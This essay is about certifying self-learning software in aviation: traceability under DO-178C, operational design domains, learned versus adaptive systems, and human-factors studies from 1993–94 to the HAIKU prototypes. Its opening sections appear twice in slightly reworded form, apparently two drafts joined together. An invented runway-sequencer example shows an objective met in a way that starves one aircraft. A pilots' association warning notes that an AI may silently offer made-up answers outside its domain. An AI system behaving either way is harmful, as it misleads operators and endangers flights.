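# Human factors in designing and assessing self-learning machines, with aviation certification as the test case

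## Self-learning software and how aircraft systems are approved

Self-learning software gets its behaviour from data or experience, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The builders of a speech recogniser, for example, choose the task, the recordings it learns from and the training procedure, and the procedure then sets thousands or millions of numerical parameters. Such software can do things that nobody knows how to write as rules, but for the same reason nobody has a complete description of what it may do.

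Aviation is a useful field for studying the problem because a passenger aircraft may not enter service until a public authority has certified that it meets the applicable safety requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for certification in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both have long experience of approving conventional software, so the parts of their practice that do not suit self-learning software can be identified fairly precisely.

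Much of the difficulty concerns people. Human factors is the discipline that studies what people can and cannot reliably do, and designs equipment, tasks and organisations accordingly. In aviation it is best known for work on pilots and air traffic controllers, but it applies equally to the engineer who chooses photographs for a training set and the assessor who decides whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, defines "error" to include wrong actions by pilots or mechanics as well as mistakes in requirements, design or implementation.

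### Approving a conventional function

A developer begins by stating the intended function, meaning what the system is for and what it must do. For example, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera-based detector of other aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied jointly with EASA. Daedalean intends the detector to supplement today's collision-avoidance equipment, which depends on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment. The camera can also detect aircraft that transmit no signal.

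Before anyone looks at code, the developer then identifies how the function could fail. In the FAA's example, software that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind, may be complex, but its failures fall into three types: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, an aircraft detector can miss an aircraft, report one that is not there, put one in the wrong place, or stop working. The developer grades each failure condition by its consequence, and the grade determines both a tolerable frequency and a development assurance level (DAL).

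| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
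| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The grade depends as much on how the device is used as on the device itself. Cima and colleagues consider using their detector to advise a pilot or to feed a fully autonomous flight computer. A missed aircraft matters more in the autonomous case because no pilot is watching for other traffic.

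The famous figure of 10⁻⁹ has rougher origins than its look suggests. When the British authority certified Concorde, it took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Assuming no more than a hundred such failure conditions on one aeroplane, the authority gave each an equal share:

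10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA still uses the number, with two reservations. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, and the figures apply only to hazards that statistics can control, such as the breakdown of components with known failure rates. (Nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ by flying and counting; the hours required are far too many.)

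Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so a failure rate describes it poorly. Developers of simple systems could once find such mistakes by testing everything. For complex systems, the FAA explains, exhaustive testing is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers therefore rely on development assurance, a set of planned, documented steps that give adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how strict those steps must be.

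The accepted guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. In outline, the developer refines the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refines those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then writes the code. At each stage the developer records how the new items correspond to the earlier ones, which engineers call traceability. The record can be followed in both directions to check that every requirement has code to carry it out and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Testers write their test cases from the requirements and, at the stricter levels, measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. The developer must remove or justify any code found to serve no requirement.

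Outsiders use "validation" and "verification" interchangeably, but they have separate meanings here. Validation checks that the requirements are complete and correct, while verification checks that the product meets them. If the detector's requirements omit balloons, a detector may pass verification and still let the aircraft hit one.

### Where the trace breaks

Daedalean's detector contains both conventional and trained software. One conventional part suppresses the output when the aircraft is less than 300 feet above the ground, because the system is meant to operate only from that height upwards. A requirement states the minimum height and a line of code compares the current height with it, so anyone who reads the line can find out why it is there. A tester tries values on either side of the minimum.

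A programmer could try to write the part of the software that finds an aircraft in a picture as a set of rules. The program might mark any compact group of pixels that is darker than the surrounding sky by some threshold, and keep the group if it appears in three successive frames. Each number in these rules could be traced to a justification; the minimum size of the group, for instance, could come from a calculation of how large a light aircraft looks at a given distance. But the rules would do badly with an aircraft seen against a hillside, or a white one in haze, and every exception the programmer adds would lead to more exceptions.

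Some function *f* maps each image *x* to the correct description of the aircraft in it, but nobody can write *f* down. Supervised learning instead computes an approximation *f̂* that fits a collection of pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), which are images with the correct answers attached. In practice the pairs are (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is the small error that people and instruments make when they supply the answers.

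In the system that Cima and colleagues describe, a 12-megapixel camera takes the picture. Ordinary software masks out the parts that show the aircraft itself, adjusts the colours to a standard range and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, turns each tile into a set of boxes, each with a category such as "rotorcraft" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks and drops tracks that do not persist. Cima and colleagues kept the tracking software conventional, although trained trackers exist, because this makes the safety analysis easier.

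The trace therefore breaks between the detector's requirements and the low-level requirements beneath them. Engineers can still trace the aircraft's requirements to the system's, and the system's to the detector's. In conventional software, a programmer would then derive low-level requirements and show that together they cover the requirement above. In a network, according to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the low-level requirements are the learned algorithm, with perhaps thousands of weights in basic arithmetic that no one can trace to a higher-level requirement. The trace resumes below that point, since engineers can still show that the software on the aircraft implements the trained network.

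Tracing from the code back up to the requirements is the hardest part. The only explanation for why a particular weight is 0.03 is that training on a particular set of images, with particular settings, produced that value. Measuring how much of the code the tests ran does not help much either, because nearly every image uses nearly all of the arithmetic.

People can trace the data. Cima and colleagues describe a paradigm in which "data and code drive the function instead of code only". In their process, some steps collect and label data against the requirements, and others train the network and evaluate it on images kept out of training. A later, independent check confirms that the team used the data properly. This recovers much of the old trace, but I would not call it the same thing. A low-level requirement covers all the cases it describes, whereas a set of images contains only examples,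 and correct results on those examples do not establish how the network behaves between them.

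## Self-learning software and how aircraft systems are approved

Self-learning software gets its behaviour from data or experience, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, the builders of a speech recogniser choose the task, the recordings it learns from and the training procedure, and the procedure then sets thousands or millions of numerical parameters. Because nobody has to write the rules, such software can do things that nobody knows how to express as rules, but this also means that nobody has a full description of what it may do.

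Aviation is a useful test case because a passenger aircraft may not enter service until a public authority has certified that it meets the applicable safety requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Both have long experience of approving conventional software, so one can identify fairly precisely which part of that practice self-learning software disrupts.

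Much of the difficulty concerns people. Human factors studies what people can and cannot reliably do, and fits equipment, tasks and organisations to them. Its best-known work in aviation concerns pilots and air traffic controllers, but it applies equally to the engineer who chooses the photographs for a training set and the assessor who decides whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, defines "error" broadly enough to include both a wrong action by a pilot or mechanic and a mistake in requirements, design or implementation.

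### Approving a conventional function

A developer begins by stating the system's intended function, meaning what it is for and what it must do. For example, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera-based detector of other aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and studied jointly with EASA. Daedalean intends it to supplement existing collision-avoidance equipment, which depends on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment. The camera can also detect aircraft that transmit no signal.

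The developer then identifies how the function could fail, before anyone looks at code. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, an aircraft detector can miss an aircraft, report one that is not there, put one in the wrong place, or stop working. The developer grades each failure condition by its consequence, and the grade sets both a tolerable frequency and a development assurance level (DAL).

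| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
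| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The grade depends as much on how a device is used as on the device itself. Cima and colleagues consider two uses for their detector: advising a pilot and supplying data to a fully autonomous flight computer. Missing an aircraft matters more in the autonomous case because no pilot is also watching for traffic.

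The figure of 10⁻⁹ has rougher origins than its look suggests. When the British authority certified Concorde, it took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Assuming no more than a hundred such failure conditions on one aeroplane, the authority gave each an equal share:

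10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA still uses the number, with reservations. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, and the figures apply only to hazards that statistics can control, such as the breakdown of components with known failure rates. (Nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ by flying and counting; it would take far too many hours.)

Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so a failure rate describes it badly. Developers of simple systems could find such mistakes by testing everything. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers therefore rely on development assurance,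 a set of planned, documented steps that give adequate confidence that the errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how strict those steps must be.

The usual guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. In outline, the developer refines the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refines those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then writes the code. At each stage the developer records which earlier requirements each item comes from. Engineers call this traceability, and the record shows that every requirement has code to carry it out and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Testers write their test cases from the requirements and, at the stricter levels, measure which parts of the code the tests exercised.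 The developer must remove or justify any code found to serve no requirement.

Aircraft approval distinguishes validation from verification, terms that outsiders use interchangeably. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, while verification checks that the product meets them. If the detector's requirements leave out balloons, the detector may pass verification and still give no warning of a balloon.

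### Where the trace breaks

Daedalean's detector contains both conventional and trained software, so it illustrates the contrast between them. One conventional part uses the aircraft's height above the ground to decide whether to suppress the output, and the operating conditions start at 300 feet. A requirement states the threshold height, and a line of code compares the current height with it. Anyone who reads that line can find out why it is there, and a tester checks it by trying values on either side of the threshold.

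Suppose a programmer tries to write rules for the part that must find an aircraft in a picture. The program might mark any compact group of pixels that is darker than the surrounding sky by some threshold, and keep the group if it appears in three successive frames. Each number in these rules could be traced to its source. The minimum size of the group, for instance, could come from a calculation of how large a light aircraft looks at a given distance. But the rules would do badly with an aircraft seen against a hillside, or a white one in haze, and every exception the programmer adds leads to more exceptions.

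Some function *f* maps each image *x* to the correct description of the aircraft in it, but nobody can easily write *f* down. Supervised learning instead collects pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), which are images with their correct descriptions, and computes an approximation *f̂* from them. In practice the pairs are often (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is the small error that people and instruments introduce when they supply the descriptions.

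The system that Cima and colleagues describe takes pictures with a 12-megapixel camera. Ordinary software masks out the parts of each picture that show the aircraft itself, normalises the colours and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, then draws boxes around the objects it detects in each tile. It gives each box a category, such as "rotorcraft", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary software joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks and drops tracks that do not persist. Trained trackers exist, but Cima and colleagues used conventional software for tracking because it makes the safety analysis easier.

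The trace therefore breaks only below the detector's requirements. Engineers can still trace the aircraft's requirements to the system's, and the system's to the detector's. In conventional software, a programmer would then derive low-level requirements and show that together they cover the requirement above. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a network's low-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of weights in basic arithmetic, which nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. The trace resumes below that step, because engineers can still show that the software on the aircraft implements the trained network.

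Tracing upward, from the code back to the requirements, suffers most. If a particular weight has the value 0.03, the only explanation is that training on these images with these settings produced it. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised does not help much either, because nearly every image exercises nearly all of the arithmetic.

People can trace the data. Cima and colleagues describe a paradigm in which "data and code drive the function instead of code only", and organise development around it. The team collects and labels data against the requirements, trains the network, evaluates it on images kept out of training, and later checks independently that it used the data properly. This restores much of the traceability, but is weaker than tracing code to low-level requirements. A low-level requirement covers every case it describes, whereas a set of images contains only examples,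 so correct results on them do not establish how the network behaves in the cases between.

Self-learning software is also hard to fit into conventional practice, which assigns probabilities to component failures and uses assurance to address human mistakes. Suppose the finished network misses one aircraft in every thousand pictures. Nothing in it has broken, and no programmer has made a mistake that anyone could correct. The misses have a rate, like component failures, but they result from the design, like human mistakes. The developer also cannot simply multiply the miss rates of successive frames to get a lower overall rate, because a network that misses an aircraft against a hillside in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

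### The operational design domain

A miss rate means little without the conditions under which it holds. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from the car industry, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Car makers apply the term to the whole vehicle. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for the component that contains the trained model.

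For the aircraft detector, Cima and colleagues list operating conditions of the system-level kind:

- daylight, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, in weather fit for visual flight;
- a height of at least 300 feet above the ground;
- a pitch angle within 30 degrees of level and a roll angle within 60 degrees;
- other aircraft no nearer than 10 metres.

The network's ODD needs finer detail because the network receives only pixels. It might have to list how many pixels the other aircraft covers, how strongly the aircraft contrasts with its background, and how common each combination is. The team can use this list to decide which images to collect and to check whether the collection is complete and representative. The developer makes no claims about the network outside the listed conditions.

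People write the list, however, so a condition that nobody thought of, such as a smear of insects on the lens, appears in neither the ODD nor the data. Werner and colleagues observe that EASA sets objectives for these definitions without prescribing how to meet them. They tried their method on a collision-avoidance system, and it produced a more detailed ODD than others for the same use. This supports the method, but it also means that competent engineers had defined the limits of much the same function at different levels of detail.

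### Learned systems and learning systems

All of this assumes that training ends before the aircraft flies. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during operation.

ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, works from precalculated data. Werner and colleagues note that the data are hard to fit into the memory of certified avionics. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the data in less space. The networks do not change after training. They do not reproduce the data perfectly, but engineers can compare them with the original entry by entry. The builders of a camera-based detector cannot make such a comparison for every possible picture.

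An adaptive controller is a learning system. An ordinary flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot commanded and multiplies the difference by a fixed number, the gain, to set how far the control surfaces move. If a surface is damaged, the gain that suited the undamaged aircraft may be wrong. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its gains in flight based on the difference it measures, so its gains at landing may differ from those at takeoff.

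An authority can examine a learned system before use, and again if the developer retrains it on new data. But the FAA concedes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a matter for research.

Writers on certification often call artificial intelligence in general non-deterministic, without separating systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper, contrasts standards that assume deterministic behaviour with the "adaptive and non-deterministic characteristics" of AI. Both adjectives are usually wrong for a frozen network, because it calculates with fixed numbers and gives the same output for the same image however long it has been in service. The FAA classes learned systems as fixed and deterministic,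 although the same document later refers to the "stochastic nature of AI".

Several true observations probably lie behind the mistake of calling a trained network non-deterministic. Training normally involves chance, so two training runs produce different networks, but only one of them is installed in the aircraft. Two camera frames are never quite identical, and a small difference between them may change the answer, but a deterministic function can have any degree of sensitivity to its input. The evidence about a network is also statistical. Hardware can introduce real non-determinism, because processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in varying order and round the last digits differently. This is usually harmless, but Cima and colleagues show a sample output with a confidence of 0.45 for both "fixed-wing" and "rotorcraft", and in a tie like that the rounding could determine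 the category. Some software, including many text generators, is also non-deterministic because it draws random numbers as it runs.

Calling a system non-deterministic affects what testers do, because they should repeat the same test many times on such a system. Testers learn almost nothing from showing a frozen network the same picture a thousand times, so they need a thousand different pictures. Even an adaptive controller is normally deterministic if its input includes everything that has happened to it, but it has too many possible histories to test them all.

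### Correct behaviour, and only correct behaviour

In *Certify For Success*, a position paper on human factors in certification, Small and Rouse (1994) drew a distinction that still holds between evaluation, which tests a system for its correct behaviours, and certification, which must also establish that the system exhibits *only* those behaviours. Evaluators can therefore work from a list of things the system should do, while certifiers must also consider failure conditions and any behaviour not on the list.

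No complex program meets this standard literally, and development assurance is meant to provide confidence rather than proof. But tracing each piece of code up to the reason for it is the main way conventional practice comes close to showing that software does only what is intended, and training damages this upward trace. Pictures in which the detector finds the aircraft are evidence for evaluation, but they provide little information about how it would perform on pictures that were never taken.

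Small and Rouse add that a certifiable system should have no unpredictable failure conditions. When they built a certifiable software tool, they had to pay special attention to programming techniques such as dynamic memory allocation, which can lead a program to use memory that already serves another purpose. A frozen network can avoid such techniques and run the same sequence of operations every time, but it could still fail their standard because its unpredictable failures come from the input. They also held that a system with no predecessor is too risky to certify. The FAA is less strict and wants developers to gain experience in low-risk uses first.

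Small and Rouse also wanted the certification team to be independent of the designers and its members to hold certificates of their own. They listed twenty issues in which the team should be competent, from workload to human error. As might be expected in 1994, the list does not include judging a training set. Thirty years later, the FAA acknowledged that it could not rely on its conventional aviation experience for AI, and reported hiring certification specialists with a background in it.

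When a safety case depends on the crew noticing a problem and acting on it, the FAA expects the applicant to verify that the crew will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, with advice from human factors specialists where appropriate. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. A detector that misses an aircraft gives no indication, so a developer who relies on the pilot's own lookout as the safeguard has to show that pilots still look for other aircraft when a detector is on board. The FAA also points out that responsibility moves to the system's designer when automation takes over a pilot's task, and it warns against describing the software as a colleague because that obscures who is responsible.

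Anyone who wants to put self-learning software on an aircraft faces three questions. What requirements, data, limits and judgement must people supply when no programmer writes the software's behaviour? How far can they understand and limit what the software may do, including in conditions they did not test? Given those answers, which systems can an authority certify, and for what uses?

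## What people must decide: design studies, interviews and surveys

A training algorithm changes a model's parameters to reduce some number, usually a measure of error on a set of examples. People must judge whether the examples resemble real traffic, whether the answers attached to them are right, and whether a low number is useful, because the algorithm cannot check these things. Kirwan (2025) points out in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that developers also choose which data to use for training and which to keep for testing, set the hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), and sometimes pick the algorithm by trial and error.

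Barry Kirwan works for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. He studied three prototypes from HAIKU, a research project funded by the European Union, and they are useful examples of what designers have to decide:

- FOCUS helps a single pilot after a shock such as a lightning strike, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It detects the startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, follows the pilot's eyes, and highlights the instrument the pilot ought to be looking at.
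- COMBI proposes up to three airports when weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate. It takes less than a minute, where a crew needs 12 to 15.
- ISA suggests to a tower controller the order in which aircraft should land on and take off from a single runway.

### Function, limits, data and labels

The company that builds a system usually writes its intended function, with more or less help from the people who will use it. No later verification will catch a mistake in that function. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021), for example, a test pilot described a project whose engineers wanted to prevent the aircraft from entering forbidden areas. He told them that the system could warn the pilot but must never block the aircraft, because the mission might lie inside such an area. The engineers' rule involved no learning, and it could have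 passed every test written from its requirement.

The developer also proposes the ODD, and the authority has to be satisfied with it. The developer must list the conditions and decide what the system does at their boundary. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), warns that a system may stop responding at the limits of its ODD, or offer a made-up solution, without making this clear to the user. For COMBI, an airport missing from its database would be easy to recognise, but a weather pattern unlike any in its training data would be much harder.

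Engineers choose the data, often from whatever already exists. ISA's designers used tens of thousands of landings in varied conditions to predict arrivals at Alicante airport in Spain. These data were a sensible choice for Alicante, but they provide little evidence about an airport with a different mix of aircraft or different runway exits. Clerical accuracy also matters. When pilots and controllers noticed something wrong in the HAIKU simulations, the cause was usually an error in the system's database.

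Much of the useful data also records people at work. Airlines collect flight data to monitor safety, and pilots agree to this on condition that nobody uses the data for anything else. ECA and IFALPA want any use for AI to require separate, collective consent, and want the professionals who generate the data to share in its commercial value. If pilots at only some airlines consent, the training set will represent only those airlines, so consent affects the model as well as the pilots' rights.

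Labels are the answers that a model learns to reproduce. When a labeller draws a box around an aircraft in a photograph, the label is objectively right or wrong, and another instrument can sometimes confirm it. COMBI recommends diversion airports, and the best choice has no comparable objective answer. It depends on fuel, runway, weather, the airline's maintenance contracts and the passengers' onward journeys, and the designers were still adjusting the training to fit the recommendations to pilots' expertise and preferences. The correct answer is therefore an opinion, and whoever picks the pilots to consult strongly influences what the model learns.

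FOCUS uses the standard operating procedures for each emergency to determine where a pilot should look. These procedures are a reasonable source, but a pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues stressed that the captain may depart from them when a situation is too complex. A system that treats the procedure as the right answer will count a justified departure as a lapse of attention.

### An objective met in the wrong way

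The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Data scientists normally write it, and pilots and controllers may never see it. Their intentions usually include conditions that seem too obvious to write down, and the algorithm has no access to those conditions.

Suppose a team trains a runway sequencer with the objective of minimising total waiting time. (The example and its figures are invented, and Kirwan reports no such behaviour in ISA.) Thirty jets are queuing to depart at intervals of two minutes when a light aircraft joins them. A light aircraft needs an extra minute behind a jet for the air to settle, so giving it a slot uses three minutes of runway time and delays every jet behind it by three minutes. If the sequencer lets *k* jets go first, the light aircraft waits 2*k* minutes for them and the other 30 − *k* jets wait three minutes each:

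added delay = 2*k* + 3(30 − *k*) = 90 − *k* minutes.

The total is lowest when *k* is 30. Each jet sent ahead delays the light aircraft by two minutes but saves the jet three, so sending one more always lowers the total. If new jets keep joining the queue, the light aircraft never leaves, even though the sequencer has met its objective perfectly. Any controller would have let the light aircraft go after a few jets, and would have thought this too obvious to need saying.

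The team can repair the objective, but each repair requires another judgement. If they cap the wait at 20 minutes, the sequencer will hold light aircraft for as close to 20 minutes as it can. If they square each waiting time before adding, long waits count for more, but the team has then decided how many short delays equal one long one.

In this example an engineer can find the fault by working through the formula by hand. A trained network has no such formula to inspect, and the fault would appear only in tests that included light aircraft at busy times. Scoring the network on its own objective would not reveal the fault either, because the network does very well by that measure. The team needs a second measure, such as the longest time any one aircraft waited, chosen by someone who knows what controllers are trying to achieve. The HAIKU prototypes differ in how much the user can correct.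 A crew using COMBI can change the priorities among its goals, whereas controllers cannot modify ISA's parameters but can reject its suggestions or switch it off.

### Hazards, error rates and the division of work

Safety specialists compile the hazard list, preferably with users present. All three HAIKU teams held sessions using HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a group works through a system and asks how each part could deviate from its intended operation. Pilots and controllers who had tried the prototypes in simulation took part. If nobody lists a hazard, it gets no grade, and therefore no safety requirement or test.

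Kirwan thinks the existing methods can be used for AI, but that analysts lack two kinds of knowledge they need to apply them. Analysts have general names for AI failures, such as biased data and rare "edge cases", but cannot say when a given kind of model, with its particular data and use, is likely to fail in these ways. They know even less about how people and AI fail together. Many of these joint failures are called "complacency", but analysts cannot use the term to predict when they will happen. Kirwan asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to be complacent and the AI can fail.

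The authority's severity table limits how often a failure may happen, but the developer still has to balance missed aircraft against false alerts. Suppose a detector makes one decision per second, or 3,600 an hour. If one decision in a thousand is a false alert, the pilot gets 3.6 false alerts an hour. If a real conflict arises once in a hundred hours, that is 360 false alerts for each real one. The developer can require more confidence before the detector reports anything, but the detector will then miss more aircraft. The right balance depends on how pilots respond to repeated false alerts. Many of the pilots and controllers in HAIKU said that one serious mistake would break their trust for good and that they would stop using the tool.

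Finally, someone must divide the work between the system and its operator. Designers have often automated what they could and left the rest to people, whether or not people are good at it. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* described how this leaves operators with exhausting monitoring and a need for more training, because they must be ready for rare but critical interventions. A designer who expects the operator to step in is predicting human behaviour, and Boeing's predictions about pilots of the 737 MAX proved wrong.

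ECA and IFALPA insist that an AI system should present a pilot with options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should then choose an option, or none, and start any action. COMBI comes close to this. In ISA, by contrast, the new sequence takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. FOCUS highlights one instrument at a time and offers no options. A side display provides an explanation, but pilots in the simulated emergency had little time for it. A menu of instruments with confidence levels would be useless to someone who has just been startled. The associations' rule therefore suits decisions that take minutes much better than those that take seconds. FOCUS still follows the part of the rule that matters most to them, because the pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can cancel the help at any time.

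### Certifying the human part

Aviation specialists were debating most of these questions before trained networks were a practical prospect in the cockpit. In July 1993, Eurocontrol, the FAA, NASA, the French civil aviation authority and others sponsored a meeting at the Château de Bonas, near Toulouse, to start applying human factors to certification. *Human Factors Certification of Advanced Aviation Technologies* (Wise, Hopkin and Garland, 1994) collects the papers, including Small and Rouse's on certifying only correct behaviour. The editors observed that validation and certification procedures had developed separately for different parts of a system, and that none could deal with the whole system as it actually works.

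The immediate worry was the "glass cockpit", in which screens and flight management computers had replaced dials and much manual flying. Paries noted in *Some Inadequacies Of The Current Human Factors Certification Process Of Advanced Aircraft* that automation-related accidents seemed to make up a growing share of accidents in these aircraft, even though all had been properly certificated.

In *Does Human Cognition Allow Human Factors (HF) Certification of Advanced Aircrew Systems?*, MacLeod and Taylor argued that people in complex systems now mostly supervise, judge and decide. To certify their part, an assessor needs sound applied knowledge of how they think, which MacLeod and Taylor held that neither engineering nor psychology had. They concluded that any human factors certification of such systems must be "carefully qualified".

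One of their examples shows that the engineering methods miss the judgement behind a pilot's actions. During a flight, the navigation computer updates the aircraft's position on a fixed schedule, while the pilot radios ahead to ask about the weather. An analyst can list both as tasks. But the pilot may have called because the sky did not match the forecast, or because he overheard another crew asking about a nearby airfield, and on another day he might not call at all. The task list leaves out how he decided, which a designer would have to understand before handing the task to a machine. A training set built from recorded actions has the same gap, because it seldom includes the pilots' reasons.

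P. A. Hancock, in the volume that Wise and colleagues edited, attacked certification itself. He wrote that a system is stable, in transition or failed, and that certification is unnecessary when it is stable, impossible when it is in transition and irrelevant once it has failed. His more careful argument concerns systems so expensive that their owners want them to cope with unforeseen conditions. Such a system can adapt only if its designers leave its behaviour partly unspecified. But a certificate is a guarantee about future operation, and nobody can guarantee how a system will behave in all phases of operation if its designers deliberately left some of that behaviour open.

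This describes the problem with learning systems well, since they change in service for exactly the reason Hancock gives. It applies less well to a learned system, whose behaviour is fixed, though unknown in places. The argument also proves less than he wanted, because he concedes that certification is an assessment of probability, rather like a customer warranty, and a warranty can be useful without being infallible. An authority can also certify a narrower claim, for instance that an adaptive controller will never move a control surface beyond a stated limit, while leaving open what it does within that limit. Hancock rejected fatalism and wanted research on systems with a demonstrated ability to recover to a stable state.

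In the most practical paper, *Advanced Automated Glass Cockpit Certification*, Amalberti and Wilbaux (1994) of the French authority pointed out that most of the official pilots who fly an aircraft during certification have less than 200 hours' experience on it. Field studies indicated that the way pilots fly a glass cockpit keeps changing significantly until 800 hours and perhaps beyond, almost twice as long as in a conventional cockpit. Up to about 400 hours, the main risks come from too much or too little confidence, which leads pilots to take the system into regions they do not understand or to hesitate over the right action. Later, as they come to trust the system, they make more routine errors and take more shortcuts, which a certification campaign flown by pilots new to the aircraft cannot reveal.

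They suggested a "double track" certification, with a test like the existing one supplemented by an operational one after a few months in service. An alternative was to recruit official pilots who already knew similar aircraft, alongside some novices. Kirwan wants something similar for AI, with close monitoring in the first 6 to 12 months of use. Retraining a model adds a complication that the glass cockpit did not have, because pilots may need hundreds of hours to learn a system's weaknesses, and a new version can change them.

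Amalberti and Wilbaux also warned against using counts of human error to measure safety. In 1992, Amalberti sat in the observer's seat on numerous flights and counted more than five errors per flight that crews did not immediately detect and correct. The accident rate was about one per million departures, which implies roughly five million such errors for every accident. The count comes from an unpublished report and depends on what Amalberti classed as an error, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. A design that halves the number of errors may not improve safety if the errors it removes were harmless.

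### A list of requirements for designers

Thirty years later, Kirwan set out to turn this body of knowledge into questions that a design team could answer. He first limited the scope to AI systems trained for a particular task, which excluded general text generators. He then reviewed seven decades of human factors for ideas that might apply, compared them with existing European requirements and EASA's guidance on AI, and wrote requirements to fill the gaps. Bainbridge's work, for example, contributed to a question about whether a person has enough information to take over safely when the AI unexpectedly gives up control. Kirwan admits that the review was somewhat subjective and drew on his own four decades in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals.

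The resulting 165 detailed requirements cover eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, error and failure management, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. (The numbers listed for the separate categories add up to 167.) Of the 165, 51 also appear in EASA's guidance. Sense-making, the largest area, covers whether people can follow what is happening, what the AI is doing and why.

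Between December 2023 and January 2025 he went through the requirements with the three HAIKU teams, usually for a full day each. Each answer was yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, with a written justification. For FOCUS, the exercise raised 27 issues that called for design changes or further tests. The team reconsidered several points, including how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether the assistant's prompts might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and how a pilot could keep an overview while following the prompts. The teams found the process useful and at times provocative. Many of the questions about training and organisation had no answer yet because the designs were too immature.

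This is fair evidence that the list prompts designers to think of things they had missed. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 27 issues an experienced specialist would have raised in a day without the list. Kirwan developed the list within the same project as the prototypes. No one has been able to check whether systems designed with it have fewer accidents or incidents, because none of the three prototypes was in service.

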